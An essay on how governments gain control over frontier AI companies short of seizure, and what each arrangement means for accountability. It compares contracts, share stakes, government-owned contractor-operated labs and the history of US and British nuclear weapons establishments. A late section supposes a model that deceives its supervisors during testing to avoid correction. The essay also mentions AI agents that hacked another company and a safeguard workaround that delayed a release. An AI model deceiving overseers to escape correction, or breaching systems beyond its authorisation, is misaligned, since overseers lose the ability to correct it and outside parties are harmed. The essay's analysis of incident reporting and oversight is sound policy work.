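The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats seizure as the far end of a range of controls and argues that "soft nationalization" of American AI companies is already under way. People have used that term since 2024 to describe a government adding controls one at a time as its security worries grow. They expect a full takeover only as a last resort, partly because some leading developers belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars. Critics find the label too broad because most industries face some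 inspection and sell something to the government without being called nationalized.

### How a state gains control without a takeover

A large contract gives the customer influence over what the supplier builds next. The Pentagon is still a minor customer of the frontier AI companies. An exclusive contract to develop a model would give it more influence, because the company couldn't sell that model to anyone else.

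Security clearances let the government influence who does the work. Officials decide which employees may see classified material, and since the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts have rarely reviewed a refusal. The company needs a clearance too. If foreigners control it, the Pentagon may require that American directors it has approved run the classified business.

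Officials can also work inside a company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps inspectors at commercial nuclear power plants to observe and report. An official who can also veto experiments or sit on a management committee helps run the company, and outsiders may then find it hard to tell whether the firm or the government should answer for a bad decision.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government compel companies more directly. Under its first title, the president can require a company to accept an order for national defense and fill it before its other orders, and refusing can be a crime. Other parts of the Act let the government finance new production and demand information from industry. In 2023, President Biden used the Act to order developers of powerful AI models to share safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Congress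 has to renew most of the Act's powers periodically.

The Act works best for goods that a factory already makes. It is less clear whether the government could use it to make an AI company train a new version of its model that lacks certain refusals, because that product does not yet exist.

Buying shares is another way to gain influence, but it doesn't always bring control. When the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A "golden share" can give more control for less money because it lets the holder veto specified decisions. The government has one in US Steel, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

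Finally, the government can exclude a supplier, as it did Anthropic. The threat of exclusion makes every other request harder to refuse.

### A national project run by contractors

Some people want the government to use these tools together. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that by about 2027 or 2028 the government would have a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought start-ups could neither protect such a system from Chinese spies nor be trusted to control it. The companies could stay private. He compared their likely position to that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which build weapons to the Pentagon's requirements, and expected the main researchers to move to a secure site.

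In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended something similar, modelled on the Manhattan Project. It called for multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act.

Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and two co-authors objected that rivals would not accept American dominance. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports that they warned such a project could provoke a pre-emptive strike and predicted that countries would sabotage each other's efforts. Experts at RAND called that prediction optimistic, arguing that AI work is easier to hide than a nuclear programme and may not depend on a few buildings that an enemy could disable. Whoever is right about deterrence, the risk of sabotage matters for accountability, because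 those running a project have a strong reason to keep its location, staff and progress secret if they fear an attack.

jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier AI company, makes a more practical objection in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* In this hypothetical scenario, the government forces Anthropic to remove a model's refusals. The company complies, but a few senior researchers leave and the remaining staff work more slowly. Investors see a political risk and value the company less, which makes it harder to pay for computing power. The government rescues it in return for board seats and ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

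The scenario is invented, and the writer assumes that most of these effects reinforce one another. The nuclear laboratories recruited excellent scientists for decades under much tighter state control. But nuclear weapons designers had few other places to work, while AI researchers can quickly move to a rival. If officials accept the argument, they will probably prefer arrangements that leave the company's management alone, which may also come with fewer formal duties to explain what the company is doing.

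### What had happened by December 2026

Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act. He never carried out the threat, so no court has ruled on whether the Act allows such an order.

The government has gone further by taking shares in companies, though not in frontier AI developers. According to a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, it held stakes in 41 companies by early December, and most of these stakes were much smaller than the one in Intel, CBS News reported. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at Cato, said the administration had acquired the stakes without congressional approval. By contrast, Congress authorised the bank rescue in the 2008 financial crisis.

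Proposals for public stakes in AI companies have mostly aimed to share profits. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported in June that officials were discussing a plan under which OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that might pay dividends to American households. Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed a 50% public stake in the leading developers. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cited a July Financial Times report that Altman was suggesting a 5% stake from each leading company. None of these proposals appears to have become an agreement.

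Trump then raised the idea of a federal stake in Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use. "Maybe I should do it," he said, though he had not proposed it to the company (Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that Nvidia did not need government aid (Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026)).

A public stake would give officials a legitimate reason to ask how a company was doing. It would also give the government a financial interest in a firm it regulates and buys from. DeHaven compared this to a referee with a stake in one of the teams. If a safety failure threatened the share price, the agency that ought to publicise it would be part of a government that stood to lose money.

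The government has also gained some influence over the release of new models. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary process for giving officials access to models up to 30 days before release, and rejected compulsory licensing. Soon afterwards, the government directed a temporary restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 model because it believed someone had found a way around the safeguards. It needed neither a share of Anthropic nor a contract with the company to do this. The Cairo Review argues that the dispute showed there was no settled procedure for deciding who may delay a release.

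In late September AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to work with independent auditors who would assess whether their systems behaved as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

OpenAI cited the accord in November when it let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave confidential material out of its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi welcomes the arrangement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but says it falls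 short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. The assessors can ask questions and publish a judgement, which is most of what accountability requires, but OpenAI decides what to do in response.

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that reports to him and his chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due in mid-February 2027. Its work could continue after that or move to an agency, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

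The force has not made any rules, but its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. One of the questions in its charter is whether the law should require such reports (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Clayton has said the government should be "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*), and that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing (CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*).

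Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, is designing the reporting system. He knows the technology and the companies. But he also promotes AI in the department that buys their models, so reports of problems with a product may go first to an official who wants to keep using it. Also sending those reports to Congress or an inspector general would reduce that conflict of interest.

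Congress may require incident reports and protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that large majorities in both parties might support these measures, but he expects Trump to oppose binding rules. If every member votes, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives.

### The nuclear weapons laboratories

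The United States has already tried a long-term version of Aschenbrenner's idea. In 1943 the University of California agreed to run Los Alamos for the Army. The chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The Army needed people whom universities and companies already employed. The government kept the arrangement after the war. The Energy Department is now responsible for three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia), and private organisations run all of them.

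Under these government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) arrangements, the department repays the operator's allowable costs and adds a fee, part of which depends on a yearly assessment. When the operator changes, nearly all the employees stay and get a new employer, so the government can replace the company without losing the laboratory.

The US government was slow to use its power to open the Los Alamos contract to competition. In 2002 managers at the laboratory dismissed two investigators who had been looking into theft and missing property. The Energy Department's inspector general reported in January 2003 that laboratory officials had obscured serious problems, and sharply criticised the dismissals. Three months later the energy secretary said he would open the contract to competition for the first time in 60 years. The University of California won it again in 2005, this time with Bechtel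 and other companies. The university is also part of the team that has run Los Alamos since 2018.

The operator has sometimes lost money for poor work. In 2014, a drum of waste that Los Alamos had packed with the wrong absorbent burst in an underground repository in New Mexico, and the repository closed for almost three years. The department cut the operator's fee for that year by about 90%.

Victims of a nuclear accident at a government site can win compensation, but taxpayers pay it instead of the contractor. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government indemnifies the companies that operate its nuclear sites, paying court-ordered damages up to a limit in the billions of dollars. In 1990, people near Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for bombs, sued its former operators, Dow and Rockwell, over contamination. The companies settled with landowners for $375 million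 in 2016, and the Energy Department covered the cost.

The indemnity didn't protect Rockwell from criminal prosecution. FBI agents raided Rocky Flats in 1989, and in 1992 the company pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine. Prosecutors charged no individuals. Since 1988 the department has also been able to fine indemnified contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules. Congress at first exempted the University of California and several other operators from these fines, but largely ended that exemption in 2005.

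The inspector general can investigate the laboratories much as he would a government office, because the contracts require operators and their employees to cooperate. In 2014 he found evidence of the conflict of interest that worried Guttman. Sandia's operator, a Lockheed Martin subsidiary, had used federal money to lobby for an extension of its contract without competition. The company paid about $4.8 million to settle the next year.

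GAO's findings are less encouraging. In 1990 it put the Energy Department's contract management on its first list of high-risk government activities, because the department supervised contractors poorly and was vulnerable to waste. GAO later removed some of the department's science projects from the listing, but nuclear weapons and the clean-up of old weapons sites were still on it in 2025. In 2012 designers of a uranium plant in Tennessee found that the equipment would not fit in the planned building, a mistake that cost about $540 million. GAO reported in 2019 that more than $3.4 billion in subcontract costs had gone without required audits over ten years. It had also found that in 20 years the department issued only two violation notices for retaliation against contractors' whistleblowers.

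These failures persisted even though auditors could enter the sites and Congress knew about the problem, so access to information did not guarantee that the department would act on it.

In 1988 Congress also created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as an outside check. Its technical experts can visit the sites, read classified records and publish recommendations, and the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject them. The Energy Department tried to restrict the board's access in 2018, and Congress reaffirmed that access the following year. No equivalent body has legal access to frontier AI companies.

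### Why Britain took back its weapons establishment

Britain copied the American model in 1993, when private companies began running the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which designs and builds the country's nuclear warheads. The Ministry of Defence owned the sites. The last consortium to run AWE consisted of Lockheed Martin, with 51%, and Jacobs and Serco, with 24.5% each. In November 2020 the ministry announced that it would end the consortium's contract, and it took ownership of the operating company in July 2021.

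The ministry said the old arrangement had brought benefits but that direct ownership would simplify its relationship with AWE, make it easier to respond to future needs and give taxpayers better value. It did not say that private companies should never do such work.

Cost was a plausible reason. In January 2020 the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, had reported that a new building for assembling warheads was more than six years late and that its expected cost had risen from £734 million to about £1.8 billion. Work had begun before the design was mature, and the contract left most of the financial risk with the ministry. Better terms might have helped, but the ministry could not easily switch suppliers because it had only one warhead establishment and no alternative supplier.

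The change improved public access to records by letting people send requests to AWE directly instead of going through the ministry, because a company that the British government wholly owns is a public authority under the Freedom of Information Act. Much of what requesters want to know will still be exempt on national security grounds.

Private operation had one advantage for accountability, because prosecutors could take the operator to court over safety failures. In 2018 a court fined AWE £1 million for exposing a worker to a risk of electric shock. British health and safety law gives government departments, including the ministry, immunity from prosecution. AWE remained a separate company after 2021, so it probably did not gain that immunity.

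### A failed safety test under four arrangements

Suppose a developer tests a new model before release and finds that it deceives its supervisors to avoid being corrected. Nobody outside the company has been harmed, and the developer has to decide whom to tell.

California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but deception during a test designed to provoke it generally does not count. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that even the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company, did not meet the reporting threshold. In October 2026, federal agencies published guidance on preparing for incidents, but it is voluntary (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

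Secrecy depends partly on who commissioned the work. Under the executive order on classification, officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. They generally cannot classify the results of a company's tests of its own commercial model, but they can classify the same results if the company developed the model for the Pentagon.

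In the table, the purchase contract is assumed to have no special reporting clause, and the three other arrangements are assumed to involve classified work. No GOCO laboratory for AI exists yet, so that row is based on practice at the nuclear laboratories.

| Arrangement | Who must be told | Who else can find out | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchase | Probably no federal official. If the company releases the model, California requires it to publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks | Customers, rivals and researchers who test the released model, and an inspector general with a subpoena | The company owns the results, but many people can use the product |
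| Exclusive development contract | The contracting office, if the agreement makes test results part of the work | An inspector general and congressional committees, if they know to ask | The results can be classified, and nobody else can test the model |
| GOCO laboratory | Government officials on site, under the operating contract | An inspector general, the GAO, committees and any safety board that Congress creates | The state owns the model and most of the records |
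| Government agency | Supervisors and, for a serious failure, probably the agency's leaders | An inspector general, the GAO and committees | Officials did the test and the agency holds all the records |

An exclusive contract is the most worrying form of procurement because outsiders cannot discover a model's faults by using it. If officials forget to ask for the test results, the developer may have no duty to tell anyone about any faults it found.

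A government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory compares surprisingly well with a government agency on accountability. Its staff are not officials, but the government can write reporting duties into the contract, station its own people on site and own the records. An agency has the simplest chain of responsibility, and no company can claim its results as a trade secret. But the agency can still hide those results, as the CIA at first hid its interrogation program from its own inspector general.

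An employee's willingness to speak may matter more than any formal duty. An engineer at the laboratory or the agency who thinks managers are hiding the test can go to an inspector general with jurisdiction over her work, but at an ordinary supplier she may have to rely on state law or a journalist. The Energy Department's record on retaliation suggests that access to an inspector general does not guarantee her protection.

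### Do courts, rivals and shareholders still provide a check?

Critics of partial nationalization worry that it could let officials classify a firm's work while the firm's internal files stayed exempt from freedom-of-information law and its employees from the disciplinary rules for officials. Defenders of procurement reply that courts, rivals and shareholders still constrain a private supplier in ways that they don't constrain a government office.

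Anthropic's lawsuits are good evidence that courts can act as a check on the government. A government office could not have sued the Pentagon over its own exclusion, and the public would not have seen the emails between Amodei and Michael. But the government can weaken this check as it takes more control. The Defense Production Act protects companies from liability for damages that result from complying with an order under it. A laboratory on federal property is also exempt from much state regulation. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), the Supreme Court said that states may not directly regulate a federally owned plant that performs a federal function, even if a contractor runs it, unless Congress clearly allows it. An AI company that moved its work to such a site might no longer have to follow California's reporting rules there.

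Even when the law protects a company, the government does not always pay in its place. During the Vietnam War, chemical companies made the herbicide Agent Orange under contracts that the Defense Production Act required them to accept. They later paid $180 million to settle claims by veterans who said it had made them ill. Two of the companies asked the government to reimburse them, but the Supreme Court refused in *Hercules v. United States* (1996). The agency that had ordered the herbicide did not have to answer for it in court.

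Shareholders are a weaker check on safety. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, Anthropic went public in November 2026, so it now has to publish regular financial reports and describe the main risks to its business. It would have to include a failed test in those reports only if the failure mattered enough to investors, and even then it could describe the failure in general terms. Securities law lets an agency head, acting with the president's authority, exempt a company in writing from the usual bookkeeping rules for national security work. Shareholders may also welcome a profitable secret government contract.

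Competition offers the most protection when the government buys a product that many companies sell. The Pentagon could replace Claude because OpenAI and Google already had comparable models. Competitors also have an incentive to point out each other's faults. An exclusive contract removes most of this competitive pressure. Other firms cannot examine the model, and after a few years they may no longer have the cleared staff or computing power to take over the work.

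An AI company with an exclusive government contract would normally keep the model, the data centres and the employment contracts, unlike the contractor at Los Alamos. To be able to replace a failing AI contractor as it can at Los Alamos, the government would need at least a right to keep using the model's weights, along with the test records and enough of its own experts to run the model.
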